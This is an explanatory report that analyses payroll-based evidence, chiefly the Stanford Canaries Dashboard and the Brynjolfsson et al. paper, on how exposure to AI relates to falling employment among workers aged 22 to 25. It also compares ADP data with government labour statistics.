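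To compare groups of different sizes, the researchers divide each group's monthly headcount by its headcount in November 2022. The resulting index is 1 for every group in November 2022, and a value of 0.89 means employment is 11 percent lower than in that month.

For the headline figure, they combine the five quintiles into two groups. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Suppose the sample had exactly 100,000 workers of this age in November 2022, divided between the two groups in the same proportions as the real sample:

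| | Two most exposed quintiles | Other three quintiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in November 2022 | 57,000 | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Workers in June 2026 | 50,730 | 47,300 | 98,030 |
| Index in June 2026 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, they would have had 62,700 young workers in June 2026. They had 50,730, which is 11,970 fewer, or 19 percent of 62,700. This is the kept-pace shortfall, and it follows directly from the two index values:

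1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also describe the gap as 21 percentage points, the difference between growth of 10 percent and a fall of 11 percent. The missing 11,970 workers are 21 percent of the 57,000 at the start and 19 percent of the 62,700 that the exposed occupations would have had if they had kept pace, so both figures are correct.

In this example, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 6,270. The other 5,700 workers in the shortfall are those these occupations would have added if they had grown as fast as the less-exposed ones. Almost half of the shortfall therefore comes from growth in less-exposed occupations, so neither 19 nor 21 percent is the share of young workers in exposed occupations who lost their jobs. If hospitals and warehouses had hired fewer young people, the shortfall would have been smaller, even with the same number of young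 programmers and accountants.

The measure also counts some changes twice. Suppose 1,000 young people who would have worked in exposed occupations take less-exposed jobs instead, and nothing else changes. Exposed employment falls from 57,000 to 56,000, and less-exposed employment rises from 43,000 to 44,000. The shortfall is then 4 percent, although exposed employment fell only 1.8 percent and total employment among young people did not change. The kept-pace shortfall is a good measure of how far two groups have moved apart, but using it to estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed would be a mistake.

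Two other figures are easy to confuse with it. One is the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles alone, which is coincidentally also about 19 percentage points. The other is the change per year, which the dashboard often gives. A fall of 11 percent over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026 is about 3.2 percent a year, so an annual figure from the dashboard can look much milder than the paper's headline figure even when the underlying trend is similar.

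### What the gap does to total youth employment

The gap is large, yet the total number of young workers in the sample has hardly changed. To see why, multiply each group's growth by its share of employment in November 2022:

- The two most exposed quintiles: 57% × −11% = −6.3 percentage points
- The other three quintiles: 43% × 10% = +4.3 percentage points

The total is a fall of about 2 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report 1.9 percent from the unrounded data. Growth in less-exposed occupations offset roughly two-thirds of the decline in the exposed ones.

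The researchers conclude that falling employment in exposed occupations accounts for this age group's weak employment growth overall. This is arithmetically correct, since total employment would have grown by 10 percent if the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the less-exposed ones. But this assumes the less-exposed occupations would still have grown as much. If some of their new workers were people who could not find an office job, total employment would have grown by less than 10 percent.

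### Why 13, 16 and 19 percent are not one series

The three main versions of the paper had headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 percent. The researchers changed their method between the second version and the third, so the rise from 16 to 19 percent doesn't necessarily mean the gap grew by three points.

The first two figures come from the paper's within-firm regression. In simplified form, the model for each age group is:

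log of expected employment = firm-and-quintile effect + firm-and-month effect + exposure gap

The firm-and-quintile effect accounts for lasting differences between firms in how many people they employ in exposed jobs. The firm-and-month effect removes anything that changes employment by the same percentage in all of a firm's exposure groups, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. The exposure gap is the remaining change in a given quintile's employment relative to the least exposed quintile at the same firms.

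In a made-up example, a software company has 90 young workers in exposed jobs and 10 in less-exposed ones, and a warehouse company has the reverse. The software company loses a big customer and cuts both groups by 10 percent, while the warehouse company keeps all its workers. Across the two companies, exposed employment falls from 100 to 91 and less-exposed employment from 100 to 99. Comparing these totals directly gives an 8 percent shortfall in exposed employment. The regression gives zero, because both groups changed by the same percentage within each company.

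The regression also leaves out many employers. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms that had at least ten workers in the age group every month and averaged about two from each exposure quintile. They say they switched to the plain comparison, which needs no such rule, because it is simple and requires no modeling choices.

The table shows both methods for all three versions. The within-firm estimates compare the most exposed quintile with the least exposed, under the same rules for including firms.

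| Version | Records through | Headline | Plain comparison | Within-firm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | – | 14% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 19% | 5%, not clearly different from zero |

The first two headline figures, 13 percent in August 2025 and 16 percent in November 2025, are slightly higher than the estimates behind them. The model produces results in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes but not for larger ones. The August estimate of 11.7 log points is a fall of 11 percent, and the 15 log points given in the November text are a fall of 14 percent. The researchers may have converted the numbers in the wrong direction, because when exposed employment is 15 log points below the comparison group, the comparison group is 16 percent above it.

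By the plain comparison, the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent in 11 months, a smaller increase than the jump from 13 to 19 suggests. Part of this increase may come from changes in method rather than the labor market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the 15 percent as the figure for the July 2025 "data vintage." If this means the data as they stood at the time, the later figure also reflects the new conversion table and the filling in of missing job codes, which makes the decline steeper.

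The within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank instead. The latest estimate, which uses looser rules that let in more small firms, is about 7 percent and statistically significant. If the researchers had kept their original headline measure, the headline gap in the August 2026 version would have been smaller than in either earlier version.

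## What the payroll data have shown since November 2022

When the Canaries Dashboard opened in June 2026, its records ran through April. Since November 2022, employment across all ages had grown by an average of 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed quintile and 2.0 percent in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Among early-career workers, those aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by an average of 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed quintile and grown by 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

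Over the 41 months to April 2026, these rates add up to a fall of about 12 percent in the employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile of occupations and a rise of about 7 percent in the least exposed quintile. For workers of all ages, they add up to growth of about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile and 7 percent in the least exposed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile is therefore about 18 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the least exposed quintile. This is close to the paper's 19 percent, though the paper groups the occupations differently.

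The lab's 1.1 percent figure is the annual rate of employment growth in exposed occupations, and it does not show whether employment grew faster or slower before ChatGPT. Richardson wrote at the launch that annual employment growth in these occupations "has increased by 1.1 percent," and Lichtenberg repeated this in Fortune. Taken literally, that wording would mean that growth sped up after ChatGPT.

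Young workers make up only roughly 6 or 7 percent of employment in the exposed occupations, but they account for a large part of the small gap in all-ages employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles. If their employment in the most exposed quintile had risen by 7 percent instead of falling by 12, the whole quintile would have grown by about 5 percent rather than 4, closing more than a third of the gap.

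### The monthly releases

Richardson's monthly summaries compare employment with the same month a year earlier. The table sets her first two beside the launch averages.

| | Average per year, November 2022 to April 2026 | Year to June 2026 | Year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, most exposed | +1.1% | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages, least exposed | +2.0% | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25, most exposed | −3.8% | −4.3% | −3.0% |
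| Ages 22–25, least exposed | +2.0% | flat | flat |
| Ages 26–30, most exposed | – | −2.6% | −2.1% |
| Ages 26–30, least exposed | – | +0.9% | +1.8% |

Employment growth has slowed in both exposed and less-exposed jobs. For young workers, the employment gap between the most and least exposed quintiles had been growing by almost 6 percentage points a year up to April. It grew by about 4 points in the year to June and 3 points in the year to July. The gap is apparently widening more slowly, mainly because young workers' employment in the least exposed jobs has stopped growing. Two months of data are limited evidence, though, and the set of firms changes slightly with each release.

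The decline in exposed jobs had steepened earlier. Lichtenberg puts it at 2.8 percent up to April 2024 and at more than 4 percent a year after that. The average monthly fall is only about 0.3 percent, and Brynjolfsson warned that monthly movements are noisy.

By July 2026, Richardson had counted 34 straight months of contraction for young workers in highly exposed jobs, starting in October 2023. She appears to be counting months in which employment was lower than a year earlier. Consecutive comparisons cover mostly the same months, so a single bad half-year can keep the streak going for a long time. The streak is therefore weaker evidence than 34 separate monthly declines would be.

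The lab updated the dashboard again on October 21, 2026, but the written findings gave no newer growth rates for the main age and exposure groups and still used the July release to describe the sample.

### How far up the age range the gap reaches

The August 2026 version of the paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 4 percent. The 6 percent figure is a poor measure of national job growth because the sample includes only firms that survived. Comparing the two figures is more useful, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret the difference as at most a mild slowdown in exposed work.

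Employment fell by about 2 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 and grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among those aged 35 to 40. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10 percent even in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations.

The researchers' summary that experienced workers show no comparable gap holds for workers over 35, but workers in their late twenties fall between them and the youngest group. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 7 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 19 points among those aged 22 to 25. In the second-most exposed quintile, the relative declines were 9 points for those aged 26 to 30 and 16 points for those aged 22 to 25. All four estimates are statistically significant. In the smaller sample of firms present since 2018, the estimates for workers aged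 26 to 30 shrink to 5 and 6 points, and only the 6-point estimate is clearly different from zero.

The monthly figures also show a gap between the most and least exposed jobs for workers in their late twenties. In the year to July, the gap was larger for workers aged 26 to 30 (3.9 points) than for those aged 22 to 25 (3 points). The order may change from one month to the next, and it was different in June.

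Part of the gap's spread to older workers could be due to the passage of time. Someone whom a firm would have hired at 23 in the summer of 2023 would now be 26. If firms hired too few young people then to keep up their numbers, the shortage moves into the next age group as that cohort ages, even if employers treat 28-year-olds as they did before. The spread therefore does not have to mean that AI has started to do the work of more experienced people.

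### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Employment in a group can shrink because more people leave or because fewer people join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated yearly hiring and separation rates for each age group and exposure quintile to find out which had happened.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen at all ages and exposure levels, in what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labor market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. If employers were pushing young staff out of exposed jobs, we would expect a smaller drop in the most exposed quintile. But a gap in hiring opened between more- and less-exposed young workers after 2022.

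Employment in an age group can fall even when fewer people leave their jobs, if hiring falls by more. Suppose a group of firms employs 1,000 analysts aged 22 to 25. In a normal year, 250 of them turn 26, another 250 leave their firms, and the firms hire 500 new analysts in this age group, so the total stays at 1,000. The next year, 250 again turn 26 and only 240 leave, but the firms hire only 460. The total falls by 3 percent, to 970.

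The age band covers only four years, so about a quarter of its members age out every year, and it depends on constant hiring more than any older group does. The researchers found no meaningful change in how fast people age out of the band or how often they switch between exposure quintiles.

This dependence on hiring suggests that a general hiring slowdown could also explain the gap. A slowdown would hurt young people most, and it could hurt those in exposed occupations more than others. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them take their first job at 22 or later, whereas a 23-year-old home health aide may already have been working for years. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, where this difference should matter less. They also found one among workers aged 18 to 21, although that group is small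 and its numbers fluctuate a lot.

The finding on separations is easy to overstate because ADP's records do not distinguish layoffs from resignations. People tend to resign less when jobs are scarce, so a drop in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs. The paper cites Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California. Separation and hiring rates also affect each other, since a firm that loses fewer people has fewer vacancies to fill.

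If the finding holds, young people who already had jobs in exposed occupations have mostly kept them or left at the usual pace. The people harmed are those still trying to get such jobs, and payroll records can't be used to count them.

### Four occupations

The dashboard tracks four occupations separately, including software developers and customer service representatives, which are both in the most exposed quintile. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth at older ages. Customer service representatives follow a similar pattern, with noticeable declines up to age 30 and growth after that.

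Stock clerks are in the second-least exposed quintile, and their employment trends hardly differ by age. Home health aides belong to a cluster of occupations that spans the two least exposed quintiles. In that cluster the order is reversed, and the youngest workers have seen the largest employment gains.

Comparing age groups within an occupation is a useful check. The number of 45-year-old software developers has grown, but we would expect it to fall along with the number of younger ones if companies simply needed fewer developers. The comparison doesn't show why companies have come to prefer experienced developers, because a firm with little money for hiring might make the same choice without any AI.

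The lab chose these four occupations as illustrations, so they could make the pattern look too neat. Across a broader set of occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment rose between November 2022 and June 2026 in about 60 percent of the least exposed occupations and about 30 percent of the most exposed. The pattern clearly extends beyond programmers and call centers, but it has many exceptions, so a young person choosing a career could not infer much from a single occupation's exposure score.

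### Automation and complementary usage

Some of the exceptions might come from how people use AI in each occupation. Both the dashboard and the paper test this with the automation and complementary shares from the Anthropic Economic Index.

On the dashboard, young workers' employment has fallen or grown more slowly in occupations with a higher share of automation. The lab found no clear relationship between their employment and complementary usage. Richardson made a stronger claim, writing that occupations suited to complementary usage have shown "more enduring employment growth" than those where AI automates work. Both can be true, because complementary occupations can do better than automated ones even if employment doesn't rise with complementary usage.

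The three measures of AI usage (automation, complementary usage and total usage) overlap, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues put all three into one regression for each age group. They report the results per standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ. If two occupations had the same total usage and complementary share but automation shares one standard deviation apart, early-career employment would have grown about 10 percentage points less by June 2026 in the one with the higher automation share.

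The table lists the estimates from the March 2025 usage data, then those from the three later releases combined. All are in percentage points of employment growth since November 2022.

| Age group | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later data | Complementary, March 2025 | Complementary, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
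| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

The automation result is the stronger of the two. It is large for the youngest workers, much smaller for those in their late twenties, and close to zero for people over 40. The numbers are similar in both sets of usage data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the contrast between young and experienced workers their most direct evidence about the mechanism.

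For complementary usage, only the gains among workers over 40 are statistically significant, and the estimate for those over 50 is barely so in the March 2025 data. The estimates for workers under 40 are small, and all of them change sign between the two sets of data. The payroll records therefore provide some evidence that AI helps experienced workers, but hardly any that complementary usage creates jobs for beginners.

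The hopeful reading for older workers also has an exception. In the March 2025 data, employment of people over 50 grew about 3.7 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of total Claude usage. This shortfall is larger than their gain from complementary usage. The estimate from the later data is even more negative, but too imprecise to mean much.

As with automation, ranking occupations by complementary share partly ranks them by how much people use Claude. The average occupation in the lowest fifth accounts for 0.01 percent of Claude conversations, and the average in the top fifth accounts for 0.33 percent.

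Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the age difference comes from the kind of knowledge each job needs. They scored occupations on codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, gained through practice. They based the first score mainly on how much formal education a job requires, and the second on work experience and on-the-job training. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations where codified knowledge mattered more, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in those where tacit knowledge mattered more.

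This fits the idea that a language model can reproduce textbook knowledge but not what a person learns in ten years on the job. However, once the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the result for experienced workers remains statistically significant but the result for young workers does not. The latter may therefore reflect little more than young workers doing worse in graduate jobs.

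### Little change in base pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay trends by age or exposure, even though we might expect pay in exposed jobs to fall if employers want fewer young workers in them.

Average pay can mislead here because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, so its average rises even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs for both young and older workers. Starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure among young new hires, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones. All these differences are small compared with the employment gap of roughly 20 percentage points.

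Young software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, although the difference narrowed toward mid-2026. Firms may have cut back most on their lowest-paid junior hires, which would raise the average pay of those who remained. Fewer young people may also have been available for these jobs, which would raise pay and reduce hiring.

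The researchers offer two explanations for the general lack of movement in pay. One is that employers are slow to change salaries and find it easier to leave a position empty. The other is that automation could be pushing pay both up and down, with the two effects cancelling out. This draws on Autor and Thompson (2025), who argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. If a machine takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more skill and may pay better. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall.

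Because the data cover base salary only, it is safer to say that salaries have not adjusted than that pay has not.

### Women and men

Early-career employment has grown more slowly for women than for men in the dashboard's sample. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds two reasons. Women work in more exposed occupations, and their employment has also grown more slowly than men's within the same exposure group.

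| Ages 22 to 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the most exposed quintile | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share working in the second-most exposed quintile | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Most exposed quintile, change per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Least exposed quintile, change per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Most exposed quintile, change over the latest year | −5.4% | −3.1% |
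| Least exposed quintile, change over the latest year | −3.6% | +1.1% |

These figures were on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard when it was updated on July 22, 2026, and were the same on October 21, so the latest year in the table probably ends in June 2026. Richardson's June figure for both sexes together fits this, since at −4.3 percent in the most exposed jobs it is about halfway between the figures for women and men.

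About 65 percent of young women work in the two most exposed quintiles, compared with about 51 percent of young men. The lab concludes that this difference in occupations, rather than different trends within them, explains most of the gender difference related to AI. Women's employment also grew more slowly than men's in the least exposed quintile, where AI should have had little effect, so the lab does not attribute that part of the difference to exposure.

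A rough calculation from the paper's growth rates suggests that the overall difference between young women and men comes more from slower employment growth for women within quintiles than from their greater concentration in exposed work. Employment fell 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew 10 percent in the others, a difference of 21 points. Having an extra 14.5 percent of young women in exposed work would therefore lower their total growth by about 3 points over three and a half years. Growth that is slower by 1.4 to 2 points a year within quintiles, the gap in the two groups with published figures, would lower it by 5 to 7 points.

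The lab also sees some evidence that the difference between women and men is slightly larger in more exposed occupations. Since November 2022, the difference has been 2 points a year in the most exposed quintile and 1.4 points in the least exposed. Over the latest year, however, it was 2.3 points in the most exposed quintile and 4.7 points in the least exposed. The 4.7-point figure may be unreliable because relatively few young women work in the least exposed jobs. Richardson reported flat employment in those jobs for men and women combined, which would mean that women make up only about a quarter of the group.

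## What payroll records show that surveys and government statistics cannot

ADP Research reported within weeks how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had changed in the year to July 2026 in jobs more and less exposed to AI. No government source could have reliably shown this so soon, because each one lacks workers' ages or occupations, has too small a sample, or is published too late.

### Which sources could answer the question

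Two Census Bureau sources are also relevant. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators link employers' unemployment-insurance filings to information about each worker. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses every two weeks how they are doing and whether they use AI. Private companies such as Revelio Labs are another source of data, as they collect job postings and online career profiles.

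| Source | Size | Delay | Age? | Detailed occupation? | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Under 0.05 million workers a month | About three weeks | Yes | Yes | Too few young workers |
| ACS | About 1.3 million workers a year | About nine months after the year ends | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late |
| CES | 613,000 worksites | About three weeks | No | No | No |
| QCEW | Over 95% of jobs | Five to six months | No | No | No |
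| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Nearly all private jobs | About nine months | Yes | No | Only by industry |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 1.2 million businesses, in rotation | Weeks | No | No | No |
| Online profiles | Over 100 million people | Weeks | Estimated | Estimated | Partly |
| Canaries Dashboard | 4.6 million workers | Weeks | Estimated from birth year | Estimated from job title | Yes, for its own firms |

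The CES and the QCEW collect totals from employers, so they can't show changes in how experienced a firm's workers are. If a bank replaces ten junior analysts with ten experienced ones, its reported headcount stays the same.

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come closer, because they have a separate age group for workers aged 22 to 24 and count hires and separations. But they don't record occupations, so researchers have to use the average AI exposure of a whole industry, which gives a hospital's billing clerks and surgeons the same score. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau took this approach in a 2026 paper, using what the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as industry-state cells, such as insurance in Ohio.

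The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, another government survey, collects detailed occupations from employers but not workers' ages. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this survey, the CPS and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators among its data because none of them is enough on its own.

Revelio's online profiles cover about two-thirds of employed people, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026), by the economist Claudia Macaluso. However, people update their profiles when they choose, so someone who has just lost a job may leave it listed for months. Cleaners and warehouse workers are also less likely than programmers to have a profile, which weakens the comparison with work less exposed to AI.

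Job postings show whom employers say they want, which may differ from whom they hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton (2025) suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. AI could therefore increase postings for junior accountants without employers planning to hire more of them.

Even a large private dataset may not fill the gap. Vanguard (2026), the investment company, publishes monthly hiring figures from about five million workers in the retirement plans it administers. In September 2025, its sample included about 215,000 workers aged 21 to 25, comparable to the dashboard's 340,000 early-career workers. But Vanguard publishes breakdowns only by age, income and type of pay, so its figures don't separate young programmers from young nurses.

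That leaves the two household surveys, the ACS and the CPS, which record both age and occupation. The ACS is large. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), which compares ten measures of AI exposure, uses 13.1 million ACS worker records across 553 occupations and ten survey years. However, ACS results for 2026 will not appear until autumn 2027. CPS results come out sooner, but the sample is small.

### How many young developers each source contains

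If the United States has 1.9 million software developers and 7 percent of them are aged 22 to 25, there are about 130,000 young developers, or roughly one in every 1,200 workers. These are round numbers, but fairly large errors in them would not change the conclusion.

Macaluso puts the sample of the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey, at 0.03 percent of employed people. One month's sample would therefore include about 40 young developers. If the number of young developers in the workforce fell by 10 percent over a year, we would expect the sample to include about 36 a year later.

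Chance alone moves such small counts by more than that. For two separate random samples, the standard error of the change is about:

√(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.22, or 22 percent

The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or plus or minus 44 percent, which is more than four times the fall we were trying to detect.

Combining twelve months of surveys adds fewer people than records because the CPS interviews the same people more than once. It interviews the people at an address for four months, stops for eight, and then returns for four more. A year of surveys would contain about 480 records of young developers, but only about 135 different people. The table gives the same calculation for the other sources.

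| Source | Young developers | Margin on a yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, one month | 40 | ±44% |
| CPS, twelve months combined | 135 different people | ±25% |
| ACS, one year | 1,050 | ±9% |
| Canaries Dashboard | 3,700 | ±5% |
| All US workers paid through ADP | 21,000 | ±2% |

The last two rows assume that ADP's clients employ developers at the national rate and, incorrectly, that their workers are a random sample. Many of the 3,700 developers may work for a few large software companies, and a hiring freeze at one of them could move the figure by several percent. A bigger sample makes the estimates more precise for ADP's clients, but it doesn't correct for how those firms differ from firms that don't use ADP.

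The CPS gives more precise estimates for broader groups. Just under 4,000 of its respondents each month are workers aged 22 to 25. If they are split evenly between more-exposed and less-exposed occupations, the margin of error on the difference in yearly growth is about 9 percentage points, or 5 points with twelve months combined. In the ADP sample, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs widened by about 3 points in the year to July 2026, which is too small a change to confirm or rule out with the CPS.

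Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 21 percentage points since November 2022, far more than either margin. If a gap of that size exists across the country, the CPS should show it. Small samples are a good reason not to use the CPS for a single year or occupation, but they would be a poor explanation if it disagreed with ADP about the whole period.

### Employers' records instead of people's answers

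In a household survey, one person often answers for everyone at the address, and a father may not know whether his daughter's job counts as software development or technical support. ADP gets its information from her employer. This advantage is clearest for employment and pay, since ADP's occupation codes can also be wrong.

Surveys also depend on people agreeing to take part, and fewer now do. The economist Chen Yeh reports in the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* (2026) that the CES response rate fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025. Brynjolfsson puts the rate at about 58 percent before 2020 and 43 percent in 2024.

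Even employers that take part may report late. Brynjolfsson defines the response rate as the share of selected employers that have agreed to provide data, and the collection rate as the share of those employers that have provided it by a given date. In 2024, the collection rate averaged 60.4 percent for the first monthly estimate and 90.9 percent for the final one. By these definitions, only about a quarter of the selected employers had reported when the first estimate came out, because only 43 percent had agreed to provide data.

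Late survey responses are one reason the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its figures. Between January and June 2025, its revisions removed about 488,000 jobs from the first estimates. ADP's revisions made a net change of only 2,000 jobs, and the revised BLS total was just 14,000 above ADP's. This close match covers only six months, however, and Brynjolfsson helps to produce the ADP report. Since 1979, BLS revisions have removed an average of only 11,000 jobs a month.

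ADP's clients create payroll records when they pay their staff, so ADP doesn't need them to answer a survey. But some records lack job titles and some employers don't use ADP, which leaves gaps similar to those caused by survey nonresponse.

Payroll records also let researchers follow the same worker at the same firm for years. The CPS follows addresses, so if a 23-year-old moves to another city for a job, interviewers survey whoever lives at the old address next. This is a particular problem for studying early careers because young people move often. Following workers within a firm let Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate changes in hiring from changes in departures.

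ADP data are available sooner than the ACS and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, but the CPS usually comes out before the dashboard. The ADP data are unusual in combining monthly figures, detailed occupations and a large number of young workers.

### The 2025 government shutdown

The federal government shut down for 43 days from October 1, 2025, and the BLS stopped publishing employment figures. Payroll processors kept operating, and on October 28, ADP began publishing a weekly estimate of private employment. In November, the payroll company Gusto launched a monthly report on small businesses.

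The shutdown left a permanent gap in the CPS. The BLS could later collect October headcounts from employers, who had kept their records, but it did not interview households about October, so that month has no official unemployment rate. Payroll records are much less vulnerable to such interruptions because companies create them anyway.

Private estimates of the change in jobs in September 2025 conflicted, with ADP reporting a loss of 32,000 and Revelio estimating a gain of 60,000. Macaluso attributes the difference to their methods, since ADP counts people on payrolls and Revelio relies on online profiles. Without an official figure, economists had little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

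ADP's estimates did not always match the official numbers that came out later. Yeh compared ADP's monthly estimates with the BLS's for 2022 to 2025 and found a correlation of about 0.8. In about 90 percent of months, employment moved in the same direction in both, but ADP's estimate was within 10 percent of the official change in only one month in six.

In three of the last six months of 2025, ADP reported job losses while the BLS reported gains. Over four years, the two agreed on whether jobs rose or fell in 90 percent of months. That leaves only about five disagreements, more than half of which came in that half-year. Job growth was close to zero then, so a small error was enough to turn a gain into a loss. Even so, ADP's monthly figure was least reliable on whether the economy was adding jobs when people most needed to know.

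### What "Private Canaries" adds

"Private Canaries," a paper presented at the US Monetary Policy Forum in New York on March 6, 2026, is the most ambitious recent test of private data. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with AI. The economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Anil Kashyap wrote it with Fiona Greig of Vanguard, Michael Feroli of JPMorgan and Nela Richardson of ADP, according to Chicago Booth's *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* (2026).

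Researchers combined ADP's payroll data with Vanguard's retirement-plan records and JPMorgan's checking-account data to test whether they improved forecasts of official statistics. Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* (2026) reports that forecasts using both public and private data were better at predicting the BLS's first estimate of the monthly change in private jobs, the revised figure two months later, and job growth six months ahead. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) adds that the data also helped predict core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy.

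The paper's main example is 2025. That spring, ADP's figures began to show a weakening labor market, while the BLS at first reported strong job growth for May and June. In August, the BLS lowered those estimates by a combined 280,000 jobs. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, had already cited ADP's data when arguing for a rate cut, and voted against holding rates steady in July. The Fed did not cut rates until September. The paper suggests that the private data might have justified an earlier quarter-point cut.

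Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was less sure that better jobs data would have changed the decision. In *Panel Discussion on the Value of Private-Sector Data*, Daly (2026) pointed out that Fed officials were also uncertain about tariffs, taxes and inflation. In June 2025, their forecasts for that year's economic growth ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 percent. She asked the researchers to look for cases where relying on private data would have misled policymakers. The request is sensible because a single success chosen afterwards shows little about how often the method works. Three of the five authors also work for companies that supplied the data.

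Daly gave an example from the pandemic in ADP's favor that the paper leaves out. When the Fed met in late April 2020, the latest BLS report showed a loss of about 700,000 jobs. ADP's data already pointed to much larger losses, which the next BLS report confirmed on May 8.

Yeh cites the same month as a failure for ADP, whose series shows a loss of 6.1 million jobs in April 2020, while the BLS's shows 19.6 million. Both assessments can be right, because the result depends on which people ADP counts, even when the underlying records are the same. ADP's current report relies mainly on active employment, which includes the many workers who were on unpaid leave that month.

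"Private Canaries" is good evidence that payroll data contain timely information about total employment. It doesn't test the Canaries Dashboard, which uses a different sample and divides it by age and occupation. There is no monthly BLS estimate for young workers in exposed jobs that could be used for the same kind of test.

### What ADP needs from official statistics

The main strength of the CES is that the BLS knows every employer's chance of being selected. It divides each state's employers into 104 cells, based on 13 industry groups and eight size classes, and draws employers at random from each cell. If it draws two employers from a cell of 100, each gets a weight of 50. Knowing the chances of selection also lets the BLS calculate a margin of error.

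Nobody knows a firm's chance of becoming an ADP client. ADP can adjust for the industries, states and firm sizes it has too many of, but not for everything else that leads a company to outsource its payroll. ADP's data differ less from the government's Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey in this respect than they used to, because more employers now decline to answer the CES and those that still respond have partly selected themselves too.

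In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Federal Reserve economists Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) estimated how much weight to give each source. They treated the CES and an index built from ADP records as two imperfect measurements of true employment growth, which nobody observes directly. To find the best estimate of that growth, they used a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining such measurements, which gave the two roughly equal weight.

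The CES sample covered about 24 percent of private employees, but with a response rate of about 60 percent, the survey collected information on only 15 percent. ADP's payroll data covered about 20 percent.

However, Cajner and colleagues had reweighted the ADP index in that study to match the QCEW. To take an invented example, if the QCEW counts 40,000 workers at small restaurants in a state and ADP pays 4,000 of them, each ADP worker counts as ten. Without reweighting, the long-run growth rate was markedly different, but the ups and downs of the business cycle looked similar.

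The Canaries Dashboard has no such weights. The accuracy of ADP's National Employment Report depends partly on a government count, so the report's record isn't evidence that the dashboard is accurate. The lab could use the QCEW to check whether the dashboard had too many manufacturing workers, but not whether it had too many young programmers compared with young nurses. To correct for that, the lab would need the age and occupation figures in the household surveys.

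The dashboard also relies on the government for its occupational classification, the O*NET task lists behind its exposure scores, and the table for converting old codes to new ones.

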